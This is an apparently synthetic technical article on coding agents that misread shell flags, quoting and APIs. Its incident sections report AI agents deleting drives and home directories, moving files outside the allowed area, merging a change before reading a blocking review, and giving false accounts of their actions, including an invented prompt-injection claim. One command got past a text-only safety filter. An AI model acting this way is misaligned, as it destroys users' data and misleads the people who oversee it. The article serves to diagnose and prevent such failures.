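# Coding agents that act on false beliefs about command-line flags and APIs

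## How a command or API call gets its meaning, and where an agent can be wrong

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an online service, another program carries that out, and the model reads the result and writes the next one. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, run tests, move files and manage servers. Much of this work goes through the command line, where a command is a program's name followed by its arguments. Some arguments are flags, such as `-r` or `--force`, which change what the program does. There are thousands of these programs, written to no common plan, and a model often writes their flags from memory.

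Sometimes the memory is wrong. The flag may not exist, it may do something else, or it may do the right thing to too many files. "False belief" is shorthand for a mismatch between the behaviour a command relies on and the tool's real behaviour, and we use it without claiming anything about what goes on inside a model. Many of these mistakes lead only to an error message and a second try. The serious ones concern semantics, meaning what a command does when it runs, since a well-formed command can delete the wrong directory and report success.

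### From a string to an effect

Developers call the program around the model the harness. According to Anthropic's *bash tool*, a guide for developers who connect the Claude models to a shell, Claude determines the command, and the developer's application handles the shell process, the timeout and the safety checks. The model outputs a short piece of structured text with a string in a field called `command`. In Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, part of Google's agent for the terminal, the harness passes the exact string to PowerShell on Windows and to `bash -c` everywhere else. It then returns the printed output, the error output and the exit code, a number that is zero if the program reports success.

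So the first thing to interpret the string is a shell, and the program that the agent had in mind comes second. Take a command that copies some C source files with rsync, a widely used copying and backup tool:

`rsync -ai src/*.c save/dir`

GNU's *Shell Operation*, from the manual of the bash shell, lists the steps. Bash breaks the string into words and operators, obeying the quoting rules. It parses the words into commands, performs the expansions, sets up any redirections and takes them out of the argument list, runs the command, and collects the exit status. Here the first step gives four words. The third contains an unquoted asterisk, so bash replaces it with the names of the files that match. Other expansions, which the Bash Reference Manual's *Shell Expansions* lists, put a variable's value in place of its name, or the output of a command in place of the command. Bash also strips the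 quotation marks that only served to hold words together. If `src` contains `main.c` and `util.c`, rsync starts with this list of separate strings, its argument vector or argv:

`["rsync", "-ai", "src/main.c", "src/util.c", "save/dir"]`

rsync doesn't receive the asterisk, so it can't detect that the command contained one. With quotes, as in `'src/*.c'`, rsync would receive the asterisk itself, look for a file with that literal name, and fail. By contrast, `find`, the standard program for searching directories, does its own pattern matching, so `find . -name '*.tmp'` needs the quotes. Without them, if the current directory contains exactly one `.tmp` file, the shell may replace the pattern with that file's name, and `find` will then search only for that name.

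rsync's own parser then reads argv. The operating system doesn't define `-a`, which in rsync stands for seven other options, and `i` adds a printed summary of changes. The parser also fills in defaults for everything the command omits. How rsync interprets the last argument depends on the others. With two source files, it treats `save/dir` as a directory and copies both files into it. But according to the rsync manual, if the pattern matches a single file and `save/dir` does not exist, rsync copies that file to a new file called `save/dir`. A trailing slash on the destination prevents this. The agent writes the same command whether the pattern matches one file or two, and the contents of two directories determine what the command does.

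Some commands carry a string intended for a second shell, on another machine for instance, and that string goes through the whole procedure twice.

An API call (a request from one program to another through a fixed interface) doesn't go through the shell. The model fills in named fields, and a schema lists each field's name and type and whether it is required. The schema defines the call's form, but not how much the call affects, whether anyone can undo it, or what side effects it has.

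The shell tool is an example, since the harness offers it to the model as a callable function. The schema in Docker's *Shell Tool* has a required string `cmd`, an optional working directory and an optional timeout. Anthropic's *Bash tool* also takes a command as a string, but the two tools behave differently. Docker's starts a fresh shell for every call and keeps no state, while Anthropic's keeps one session open, so a change of directory lasts. Suppose a model sends `cd build` and then, as a second call, `rm -rf *`. Both calls are valid under either schema. The second call clears the build directory if the session is persistent. If the shell is fresh, it clears whatever directory the tool starts in, which may well be the whole project.

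A call also doesn't show whether its effect is permanent. The delete call in Amazon's storage service, S3, takes the names of a bucket (a storage container) and an object. If the bucket's owner has switched on versioning, S3 hides the object behind a marker and the data can be recovered; otherwise the data is gone. The same command can also have different side effects in different versions of a tool. Version 2 of AWS's command-line tool copies an object's tags along with it by default, so it may send requests to read and write tags that version 1 did not send. A copy that used to work may then fail if the account lacks permission for those requests.

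### Loud and silent failure

A loud failure is a wrong action that the tool rejects or answers with an error, so the agent can notice and try again. A silent failure is a wrong action that takes effect without an error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), a study of checks that run before an agent acts, makes this distinction measurable by fixing the intended effect before anything runs. An action is a success if its real effect matches the intended one. It is a clean failure, which is the loud kind, if the harness refuses it or it does not take effect. It is a silent failure if it takes effect but the result differs from the target. In one of the paper's examples, an edit replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line. The edit goes through but removes text it should have kept.

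When a command fails loudly, the error text goes back to the model and can help it fix the mistake. If the error is typical of the wrong shell, Docker's harness also puts a hint with the correct syntax before the output. A silent failure gives the model no error to react to. The exit code is zero because the program did what its arguments specified, even though the agent intended something else.

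An agent can also make a loud failure silent by what it adds to the command line to keep its output tidy. A command that ends in `|| true` exits with zero whatever happened before, and `2>/dev/null` discards the error text. In a pipeline, bash by default reports only the exit status of the last program.

### Five kinds of false belief

The simplest false belief is that an option, function or endpoint exists when it doesn't. In *aws cli unknown options include m3u8 for s3*, a question on a help forum, sam23 wanted to list only the video playlists in an S3 bucket and added `--include "*.m3u8"` to `aws s3 ls`. The guess was reasonable because the related copying commands have that option, but `ls` does not, and the command failed with the error "Unknown options". Models also invent functions and endpoints, which researchers call hallucinated APIs, and calls to these mostly fail with an equally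 obvious error.

An invented option doesn't always cause an error. Many Python programs parse their arguments with the standard argparse module, which by default accepts any unambiguous beginning of a long option, according to Python's documentation. Suppose a backup script's only option beginning with `--delete` is `--delete-originals`. If an agent invents `--delete`, meaning to delete old backups, the script treats it as `--delete-originals` and reports no error.

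Beliefs about parsing concern how the shell or the program splits up what the agent wrote. In the GNU version of `sed`, a program that edits text by rule, `-i` changes the file in place and `-E` switches to the extended pattern language. Single-letter flags can usually be combined in any order, but `-Ei` and `-iE` behave differently because, as GNU's manual explains, `-i` can take a backup suffix attached directly to it. `sed -iE` therefore edits in place, saves a backup with E added to the end of its name, and does not turn on extended patterns. A pattern such as `(foo)+` then stands for those literal characters, so most likely it matches nothing, the text stays the same, and `sed` exits with zero.

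When an agent leaves out an option, the tool uses its default, which may not be what the agent expects. For example, an agent that uses rsync for backups may assume that it compares the contents of files. By default, rsync compares only size and time of last modification, and skips any file where both match. If a file's contents change but its size stays the same and its timestamp is restored, rsync won't copy the new version unless the command includes `--checksum`. The command contains no error, but an agent that believes rsync already compares contents has no reason to add the flag.

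Scope is about how much a command reaches, and rsync's trailing slash is the classic case:

`rsync -avz foo:src/bar /data/tmp`

`rsync -avz foo:src/bar/ /data/tmp`

The first command creates `/data/tmp/bar` and copies into it. The second copies the contents of `bar` straight into `/data/tmp`. Confusing the two puts files in the wrong place but destroys little, apart from existing files that share a name with a copied one. The mistake is more serious with `--delete`, which removes files from the destination that the source lacks. The slash then determines whether rsync deletes extra files only from `/data/tmp/bar` or deletes everything in `/data/tmp` that is not also in `bar`. A command can also affect fewer files than intended. `find . -size -1M` matches only empty files, not all files under a megabyte. According to GNU's *find(1)* manual page, `find` rounds sizes up to whole units first,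 so a one-byte file already counts as 1M.

The last kind of belief is right somewhere else, on another platform or in another version. The in-place flag of `sed` again:

`sed -i 's/foo/bar/' test.txt`

On Linux, with GNU `sed`, this command replaces foo with bar. In FreeBSD's *SED(1)*, the backup extension after `-i` is required, and macOS requires it too. On those systems, `sed` reads the editing rule as the extension and `test.txt` as the editing rule. Since `t` is a `sed` instruction to jump to a label, the command fails visibly, but with a puzzling error about a missing label `est.txt`.

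The reverse mistake, using FreeBSD syntax with GNU `sed`, is worse. FreeBSD's example for editing without a backup is `sed -i '' -e 's/foo/bar/g' test.txt`. GNU `sed` treats the empty string as an input file name, reports that it cannot read that file, and edits `test.txt` anyway. If an agent assumes from the error that the edit failed and runs a corrected command, it applies the edit twice. The FreeBSD developer Ed Maste (2021) pointed out in *Rationalizing sed -i/-I (in-place editing) argument handling* that `-i.ext`, with the extension attached, works on FreeBSD, OpenBSD, NetBSD, macOS and GNU systems, though it leaves a backup file behind.

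Commands also differ in the same way between versions of one program. Before rsync 3.2.4, fetching a file with spaces in its name from another machine required a second layer of quotation marks. Now rsync escapes the name automatically, so the extra layer makes it look for a file with quotation marks in its name. Harnesses change too. According to older documentation, Gemini CLI ran Windows commands through `cmd.exe`, where `&&` joins two commands. It now uses `powershell.exe`, and Docker's page notes that `&&` is a syntax error in Windows PowerShell 5.1. Docker therefore names the shell and the operating system in the tool description that the model reads. A model's training text presumably includes years of different versions, mostly without dates, so this kind of error is hard to fix by improving the model's recall.

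The five categories overlap. For example, the slash in rsync is a matter of parsing that affects scope, so it could belong under either.

### "Not", "except" and "off"

Negation syntax, the way a tool expresses "not", "except" or "off", runs across all five kinds. It gets its own treatment because the result of a mistake here is so often the opposite of the request. The best-known trap is in `find`, where it is the position of a restriction that counts:

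`find . -delete -name '*.tmp'`

The command `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'` deletes everything below the current directory, though it looks like an instruction to delete only the temporary files. `find` treats what follows the starting point as a logical expression, with an implied "and" between the parts, and evaluates it from left to right for each file. For a file called `thesis.doc`, it first evaluates `-delete`, which removes the file and returns true. It tests whether the name ends in `.tmp` only after the file is gone. In the correct order, `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, the name test is false for `thesis.doc`, so `find` skips the deletion.

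GNU warns about this mistake in the manual, but it is a natural one to make because the order of flags does not matter in most programs. An agent is also slightly worse off than a person, because `find` can print warnings about dubious command lines, but by default does so only when its input comes from a terminal, which is often not the case under a harness. Even when the warnings appear, they do not change the exit code.

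Exceptions in `find` have a trap of their own. To skip a directory called `keep`, one writes

`find . -path ./keep -prune -o -name '*.tmp' -print`

and gets a correct list of files outside `keep`. The obvious next step is to replace `-print` with `-delete`. But `-delete` switches on `-depth`, which makes `find` handle the contents of a directory before the directory itself, and at that point `-prune` has nothing left to prevent. GNU `find` stops with an error at this combination unless the command also contains an explicit `-depth`. That was a good decision by its developers: the likeliest version of the accident is now loud.

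The filters for copying files to and from S3 follow another logic. AWS's *s3*, the reference page for these commands, uses an example directory with five files: `foo.txt`, `bar.txt`, `baz.jpg` and two files in a `.git` folder. Someone who wants to upload only the picture might write

`aws s3 cp /tmp/foo/ s3://bucket/ --recursive --include "*.jpg"`

and upload all five, the `.git` folder included. Every file is in by default, and `--include` does nothing except bring back files that an earlier `--exclude` took out. Later filters win over earlier ones, so the working form is `--exclude "*" --include "*.jpg"`. With the two filters swapped, the command uploads nothing. An empty upload is at least easy to spot. The corresponding removal command, `aws s3 rm`, takes the same filters, and there a lone `--include "*.log"` empties the whole location.

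In Rclone, which does the same job as AWS's tool, `--include "*.jpg"` alone selects only the .jpg files, and the documentation advises against mixing include and exclude flags in one command. AWS's tool requires both flags to get the same result. An agent that applies either tool's rule to the other will be wrong.

Switching something off is a smaller matter grammatically, and tools still disagree about it. Rsync puts `no-` in front of the option name. Programs written in Go mostly cannot do that. According to Go's *Package flag*, the documentation of the language's standard parser, turning off a yes-or-no flag requires the form `-x=false`, with an equals sign. Consider a program with such a flag, `-force`, and a number `-n` whose default is 1234:

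`tool -force false -n 5`

Given the arguments `-force false -n 5`, Go's parser sets `force` to true. It then stops at `false`, because that is the first argument that is not a flag, and never reads `-n 5`. The agent meant to turn `force` off and set `n` to 5, but the program runs with `force` on and `n` still at 1234. Whether it reports an error depends on how it handles the leftover arguments. Go doesn't allow a space between a boolean flag and its value because the meaning of `tool -x *` would then change if someone created a file called `false` or `0` and the shell expanded the asterisk to that name.

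In Python's argparse, declaring a yes-or-no option with `type=bool` looks right but misreads the value "False". The parser passes the user's text to Python's `bool` function, which turns every non-empty string, including "False", into true. In 2026 Swanson and Ostrowski, in *Expand argparse docs for type=bool with warning and alternatives*, added an example to Python's documentation in which `--verbose False` produces `verbose=True`. The behaviour is much older. The Python developer R. David Murray (2016) wrote that "we're stuck with it now" and called it an unintended consequence of letting any one-argument function serve as a type.

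The built-in help does not settle what `--verbose False` does, and may mislead the user. For an option declared this way, argparse prints `--verbose VERBOSE`, which suggests that the user should supply a value. The newer alternative creates a pair, `--verbose` and `--no-verbose`, and the help shows both. With the older and very common `store_true` declaration, the flag takes no value. `--verbose False` is then usually an error, but if the program also expects a file name, it treats `False` as that name. The same command can therefore have three outcomes, depending on the program's source code.

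### Neighbouring errors

An agent can know exactly what a command does and still issue a bad one because it is wrong about the state of the machine. In the blog post *LLMs struggle with the shell, too* (2026), a programmer describes giving agents two source directories and asking them to build a version of a program from each and track down the differences in output. The agents kept forgetting to rebuild, or changed to the wrong directory. Reading a manual page would not have helped, because they needed to check where they were.

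An agent can also misread the request. If a user asks it to remove old branches and it takes "old" to mean all but the main one, the deletion command works as the agent expected, but the agent has misunderstood the user. Or the agent may use correct syntax to follow instructions that somebody planted in a web page or file. Althoubi leaves both cases out of his study because his checker has access to the command and the local environment but not to the intent, and is designed for an agent that is buggy, not malicious.

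Real incidents combine these causes. Even the small rsync accident, in which a file ended up named `save/dir`, happened only because the agent didn't know the rule about the slash and also didn't check whether the directory existed. If it had known the rule, it would have added the slash even without checking, and if it had checked, it would probably have created the directory and not needed the rule. Whether the accident is attributed to a false belief about rsync or about the disk therefore depends partly on where the investigator stops.

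## Gemini CLI and the Windows move command, July 2025

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files while trying out Gemini CLI on Windows. The Windows command `move`, the counterpart of `mv` on Linux, almost certainly doesn't work the way most retellings describe. According to them, the agent tried to move the files into a folder that did not exist, and `move` wrote each file over the one before. This explanation came from an analysis that Gupta wrote with the help of AI, and the analysis contains the same kind of mistake that it attributes to the agent.

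### The session

Gupta works at the security firm Cyware. He is not a developer and was experimenting with "vibe coding", or building software by telling a model what one wants, according to the Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He had a test folder called `claude-code-experiments`. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project", according to readers who quoted his request in the Hacker News thread about his post.

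The agent replied that it could not rename a folder while running inside it, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. It ran `mkdir` to create `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots stand for the parent directory, so the new folder would be beside the project, outside the area that Gemini CLI was supposed to work in. Then it ran this command:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

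The agent believed both commands had worked. It noticed that the subfolders were still in their original location and went on to move them individually.

Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. He asked the agent to undo the move, but it couldn't find the files. It wrote that it could not search outside the project directory, which was now empty. After several attempts, it gave up and wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," in a message reprinted in Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025). In the same message, the agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the later `move` commands had sent the files to an unknown location.

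### The explanation that spread

The agent's message did not explain how a failed `mkdir` could make files disappear, but Gupta's post did. According to the post, if the destination doesn't exist, `move` treats its name as a new name for the file. The wildcard makes `move` handle the files one after another, so the first file becomes `anuraag_xyz project` and each later file replaces the one before it, until only the last is left. The post cited Microsoft's documentation for this.

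Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works, that AI had helped him analyse the case and write it up, and that he would like experts to check it. Other accounts rarely repeated this caveat. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) credited the mechanism to "Gupta's technical analysis" and stated as fact that the folder was never created, although the agent had written only that this was "likely". The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* is more careful, using words like "allegedly", but it also describes the moves as overwriting all but one file.

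### One file and several files

Part of the explanation is right. If someone moves a single file to a folder that doesn't exist, the file gets a new name instead. Tasmania Green (2025), in *From being moved to being renamed*, posted a good example from Windows 11. Green was in the Pictures folder, which had no subfolder called `desktop`, and typed:

`move "useful dos commands".* desktop`

The pattern matched one file. Windows printed "1 file(s) moved", but the real Desktop folder was still empty. Pictures now contained a file called `desktop`, with no extension and the same 16,238 bytes as the missing document. Nothing was lost, but because the failure was silent, Green took a while to work out what had happened.

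When several files are moved, the evidence is against the behaviour that Gupta's post claimed. Several Hacker News readers looked for it on the page the post cited and did not find it. Microsoft's current page for `move` has nothing about missing folders either. The command's built-in help, which CodeProject reproduces, allows a new file name "if you are moving only one file". CSULB's *MOVE*, an older DOS reference, requires the destination to be a directory when there is more than one file. One reader in the thread wrote that a command like the agent's therefore stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file".

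Two programs that imitate the Windows command line follow the same rule. The open-source system ReactOS has its own version of the command, and ReactOS's *move.c File Reference* shows that the code first checks whether the wildcard matches more than one file. If the destination doesn't exist, the code treats it as a file name, and if several files would go to that name, it stops with an error before moving any of them. The manual for JP Software's replacement for the Windows command prompt also describes an error message and an exit. Neither program is Microsoft's code, so this doesn't prove what Windows does. But it would be odd for both to match the official help text and a user's error message if Windows itself silently overwrote the files.

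Another reader disagreed, writing that a wildcard move creates the missing folder and that this is "easily verified", but he posted no output. The ReactOS code suggests how both readers might have seen what they described. If the wildcard matches only folders, the code renames the first one to the destination's name, which looks much like creating a new folder. This explanation is a guess, and it wouldn't apply to Gupta's directory, which also contained files.

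Linux makes the same distinction between one file and several, and here a reader did post tests. With three files `a`, `b` and `c`, and no directory called `notexist`, he ran:

`mv a b c ../notexist`

`mv` stopped with "No such file or directory". Another reader ran `mv a ../notexist` and got exit code zero, because `mv` had renamed the file. Bash expands a wildcard and passes the file names to `mv`, whereas the ReactOS version of `move` receives the asterisk and looks up the names itself. Both programs can therefore count the files and detect that they can't all be given one name.

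| Command | One file, missing destination | Several files, missing destination |
|---|---|---|
| `mv` on Linux | Renames the file, exit code zero | Error, nothing moves |
| `move` in the Windows command prompt | Renames the file, reports "1 file(s) moved" | Very probably an error, nothing moves |
| `Move-Item` in PowerShell | Renames the file | Renames the first file, then reports an error |

The last row is there because "move" in PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, is an alias for a separate command, `Move-Item`, as tldr's *move* notes. Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes what happens when text files are moved one after another to a missing folder called `Textfiles`. The first becomes a file of that name, and PowerShell then reports that the file already exists. This is close to the claimed behaviour, but it involves a different command and no overwriting.

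The accident in Gupta's post can happen, but it takes a separate command for each file. JP Software warns about exactly this. Its command prompt has a `SELECT` feature that can run `MOVE` once for every file the user picks. If the user has misspelled the destination folder, each file replaces the previous one, and at the end "only the last file will exist". An agent on Linux would get the same result from a loop:

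`for f in *.txt; do mv "$f" ../notexist; done`

Each `mv` in this loop moves only one file, so none of them stops, and by default `mv` overwrites existing files without prompting. On Windows, however, `move` prompts before replacing an existing file unless it runs from a batch script, according to Microsoft. A Hacker News reader suggested that Gemini CLI might run its commands from a batch script, which would suppress the prompt but would not split a single wildcard command into many separate ones.

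As with rsync, a slash at the end of the destination (a backslash on Windows) protects against the one-file case. A reader tried `move 1 ..\1\` on Windows with no such folder and got "The system cannot find the path specified". On Linux, `mv -t` also requires a directory. An agent that always used one of these forms would get an error instead of this silent failure when the folder was missing, without having to know beforehand whether it existed.

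### Where the files went

If the popular explanation is wrong, something else has to account for the loss, and none of the alternatives does so well. Suppose that `mkdir` did fail. The wildcard move should then have stopped with an error and left the files where they were. Yet after that command the agent found only subfolders in the project directory. That is what one would expect after a successful move, since a wildcard `move` takes the files and skips the folders. (The ReactOS code does the same whenever the wildcard matches both.)

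One reader proposed that `mkdir` may have worked, the files went into the new folder, and the agent then looked for them in the wrong place. This explanation fits the known behaviour of `move` best, and it also fits the agent's statement that it could not search outside the project directory. But Gupta searched his desktop and found no new folder, and another reader pointed out that the published output showed neither a file nor a folder with the expected name. This is a problem for the popular explanation too, because the last file should have survived under that name. Almost any account in which the commands ran as displayed has the same problem, since the moves should have left something at the destination.

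Other readers suspected that the Gemini CLI harness blocked `mkdir` because the new folder was outside the project, but then it should have blocked the move as well. One reader speculated that the harness deleted the files instead of moving them out of the permitted area, but nobody produced evidence for that.

It seems well established that Gupta asked for the move, that the agent ran or displayed the two commands and carried on as though they had worked, and that Gupta could not find his files afterwards. It is unclear whether `mkdir` failed, and whether anything overwrote the files or they were still somewhere on the disk. Gupta reported the case to Google on GitHub and attached a file which, according to the AI Incident Database, purports to be the "full powershell conversation". The word "powershell" doesn't establish which shell ran the commands, because a user can start Gemini CLI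 from a PowerShell window while the harness passes its commands to `cmd.exe`, as older documentation for the tool describes.

The most useful evidence would be the raw results that the harness received. An error from `mkdir` would confirm the first half of the popular account. If `move` works as its help text describes, a line from it reporting several files moved would show that the folder existed. Listing the parent directory right after the move would have answered most of the remaining questions and helped the agent decide whether to continue. Gupta recommended such a check after every write, which is good advice even if the rest of the analysis is wrong. Repeating the session is harder now because, according to MCP Directory's *Gemini CLI → Antigravity CLI* (2026), Google planned to end Gemini CLI access for personal accounts on 18 June 2026.

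### Asking a model what went wrong

Anyone with a Windows computer can test the claim about `move` by putting two text files in an empty folder and running `move * ..\missing`. The AI-assisted analysis instead described the command's behaviour confidently and cited a reference that did not support the description. It also placed the renamed file in the current folder, although `..` refers to the parent. These are false beliefs about what a command does, the kind of error the analysis was meant to diagnose. They damaged no files, but they also produced no error message, and a news site repeated the main one as fact.

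The agent's own admission has a different weakness, because it concerns one session and a test in an empty folder can't confirm it. Hacker News readers disagreed about whether such accounts are worth asking for. Some argued that a model has no access to its reasons and only writes what a person might say in its place. One reader suggested demonstrating this by giving a model an invented history of its actions and asking why it took them. He said the model makes up excuses for things it never did.

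The other side replied that the model can still read the session log, which is often long and which some tools don't show to the user. It can find where a command failed, or where the harness cut off the output, much faster than a person can. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it means the model's answer can only help people find things in the log, not replace it.

 The agent's "likely failed silently" is useful in that sense, because it tells an investigator to look up what `mkdir` returned.

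A case from May 2026 shows how uneven such accounts can be. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, therealjhuber describes a Claude agent that was supposed to read a review of a code change before merging it. The agent issued the merge command in the same batch as the command that fetched the review, so the merge went through before it could see the verdict, "BLOCKED". The agent described this mistake correctly in the transcript, but five minutes later, in its description of the follow-up fix, it falsely reported that somebody had tried to plant instructions in a file it was reading.

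## Deletions that reached the wrong files: quoting, variables and directory links

Gupta lost a test folder, and nobody could establish how. In 2026, users of several coding agents lost home directories and most of a drive, and in some of these cases the exact command or its output survives. The agents usually meant to delete something small and disposable, but the path changed when one shell passed it to another, a variable still held its old value, or a link inside the folder pointed outside it.

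### From PowerShell to cmd

In July 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, posted *AI coding agent Composer 2.5 (Cursor) accidentally wiped most of my Desktop* on the company's forum. The agent was building a small Android test app and wanted to clear out the previous build. It ran this command from PowerShell (the dots stand for three folders in the middle of the path):

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\User\Desktop\Imran Labs\...\app\build\""`

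`cmd /c` starts the older Windows command prompt, `cmd.exe`, and gives it one command to run. `rmdir` normally removes only an empty directory. With `/s` it removes a directory and everything in it, and `/q` turns off confirmation. The agent intended to delete one folder, `build`, but the command deleted most of the user's Desktop and nearly all of the project, and left the Git repository (the project's stored history) unusable.

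The mistake is in the characters `\"`. In bash and many programming languages, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the text. PowerShell uses the backtick for that and treats the backslash as an ordinary character, which is sensible on a system whose paths are full of backslashes. So the second quotation mark in the command, the one right after `/q \`, ends the string. PowerShell takes `rmdir /s /q \` as one argument and the path as further arguments, split at the space in "Imran Labs". It then assembles a new command line for `cmd.exe`, which doesn't treat the backslash as an escape character either. `cmd.exe` strips the remaining quotation marks and runs roughly this:

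`rmdir /s /q \ c:\Users\User\Desktop\Imran Labs\...\app\build\`

`rmdir` accepts several directories at once. The first one here is `\`, which in Windows means the root of the current drive.

The agent wrote the incident report, so its explanation deserves the same caution as the confession in the Gemini CLI case. The log lines in the report are better evidence, because thousands of them, such as `\$Recycle.Bin - Access is denied.`, start with a bare backslash, as they would if `rmdir` had started at `\`. Windows protected the system folders, but not the files the user owned. The agent also wrongly says that `/q` bypassed the Recycle Bin, which `rmdir` never uses, with or without `/q`.

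A Cursor employee replied that this was "a known class of Windows issue", already reported internally, and gave no date for a fix. He described it as `rmdir /s /q` run through `cmd /c`, with spaces in the path and broken escaping. The spaces probably matter less than he suggested. They give an agent a reason to add the inner quotation marks, but the string ends at the first `\"` whether or not the path contains spaces.

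A report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, supports this. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user describes an agent that tried to remove a temporary folder whose name contained a comma but no space:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""`

The command ran for about 14 seconds and timed out, and almost everything in the workspace was gone. The user suspected that the path had been lost and that `rmdir` had defaulted to the current directory. But `rmdir` stops with an error when it has no path. By the rules above, the target would again be `\`, this time the root of the E: drive. Yet the user reported losses only in the workspace. Codex's sandbox, which restricts where commands can write, may have blocked the deletions elsewhere, but the post does not include the permission setting. OpenAI's staff escalated the report without confirming a cause.

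A script had caused the same thing in February 2026. According to Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026), a user asked Codex for a PowerShell script to remove Python's cache folders. The script escaped its quotation marks with backslashes and called `cmd /c`, the path shrank to `\`, and the user lost the contents of an F: drive. All of these commands would have been quoted correctly in bash, so the false belief is of the "right somewhere else" kind. Controlled tests of such two-shell commands appear later, under QuoteBench.

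The drive deletions by Google's Antigravity, another coding tool with an agent, look similar, but the evidence is weaker. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes losing the personal files on a C: drive on 21 July 2026. The user had told the agent to delete the working folders it had created in that session. The agent later gave its command as `rmdir /s /q \`. Misquoting a command like Cursor's would leave exactly this, so the mechanism may well be the same. But the post has no log, and the agent may have written the lone backslash itself.

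In another Antigravity case, Saw_Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, reported that an agent had tried to remove a folder called `[id]` and deleted the whole web application around it. The agent gave its command as `cmd /c "rd /s /q"`, where `rd` is short for `rmdir`. That can't be the full command, since it contains no path. The folder's name does suggest why the agent turned to `cmd` at all. PowerShell's own delete command, `Remove-Item`, reads square brackets as a pattern, so `[id]` would match a folder called `i` or `d`. The option `-LiteralPath` switches this off. It also makes the second shell unnecessary, and the Cursor agent and the Codex user both recommended it after their accidents:

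`Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'c:\...\build' -Recurse -Force`

### `$HOME` as a temporary directory

On Linux and macOS, the environment variable `HOME` holds the path of the user's home directory. Programs read their settings from there, so developers sometimes point `HOME` at an empty folder to run a test without touching the real settings. Deleting that folder afterwards is normal.

On 16 July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained a "handful of reports" that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. He wrote that, most commonly, the model tries to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory and "mistakenly deletes $HOME instead" (quoted in Willison, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer, who had complained publicly, lost almost all the files on his Mac and posted a screenshot of the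 agent running `rm -rf`, the Unix command for deleting a directory tree without asking for confirmation.

Sottiaux didn't show a command, but it is easy to write one that does this. Suppose the real home directory is `/home/ana` and the temporary one is `/tmp/work`:

| Command in bash | What `rm` deletes |
|---|---|
| `HOME=/tmp/work; rm -rf "$HOME"` | `/tmp/work` |
| `HOME=/tmp/work rm -rf "$HOME"` | `/home/ana` |
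| `HOME=/tmp/work ./run-tests; rm -rf "$HOME"` | `/home/ana` |
| `HOME=/tmp/work bash -c 'rm -rf "$HOME"'` | `/tmp/work` |
| `HOME=/tmp/work bash -c "rm -rf $HOME"` | `/home/ana` |

The first two commands differ by a semicolon. With it, bash completes the assignment before running the next command. Without it, the assignment applies only to the environment of the program on the same line. Bash expands `$HOME` in that program's arguments before the assignment takes effect, so `rm` receives the old value, `/home/ana`, as its target. In the third command, the temporary value lasts only while the tests run. The last two commands depend on quoting. Single quotes let the inner shell expand `$HOME` to the new value, whereas double quotes let the outer shell insert the old one.

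Even with correct syntax, an agent can delete the wrong directory if the harness starts a fresh shell for every call. The agent may set `HOME` in one call and delete `$HOME` in the next, when the variable has its original value again. PowerShell's own `$HOME` variable is read-only, so trying to change it gives an error, but a script that continues after the error and deletes `$HOME` will delete the real home directory.

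None of the published accounts establishes which of these happened. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned summary of a later statement by Sottiaux, attributes the deletions to reusing system variables like `$HOME` in temporary cleanup commands. This fits every dangerous row of the table, so expansion on the same line is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

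OpenAI's remedies apply whatever the answer is. According to the same summary, the company instructed Codex not to reuse system variables, strengthened its automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), another second-hand account, adds that Codex now checks a deletion's target before running it.

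The instruction about variable names helps more than it may seem to. If the second row of the table used a new name, `workdir`, instead of `HOME`, Bash would still substitute the variable too early, but `workdir` would have no earlier value, so `rm` would receive an empty string and delete nothing. That protection disappears if the command adds anything after the variable. With an empty `workdir`, `rm -rf "$workdir"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which targets the entire file system. The CyberSec Guru, a little-known security site, describes an agent's command that became `rm -rf /*` in roughly this way. The command contained `$1`, a variable for a script's first argument, and got past a safety filter that checked only the command's text.

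### The 700 GB home directory

On 26 August 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude deleted the developer Sebastien Guillemot's home directory. Tom's Hardware attributed the deletion to a "fatal variable collision" in the headline of *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. A variable collision normally means that two pieces of code use the same name for different things, and Codex's reuse of `HOME` is loosely one too.

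Guillemot doesn't mention a collision in his own account, posted as a thread and reprinted in *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026). Agents had been filling his disk with temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable for a way to give each agent its own disposable part of `/tmp/`. When he said the resulting script felt over-complicated, Fable started an unrequested review of its design. The review set off Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the harness switched to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to block any deletion outside `/tmp/`. To prove that the script worked, the agent told it to delete the home directory, and the script didn't block the command.

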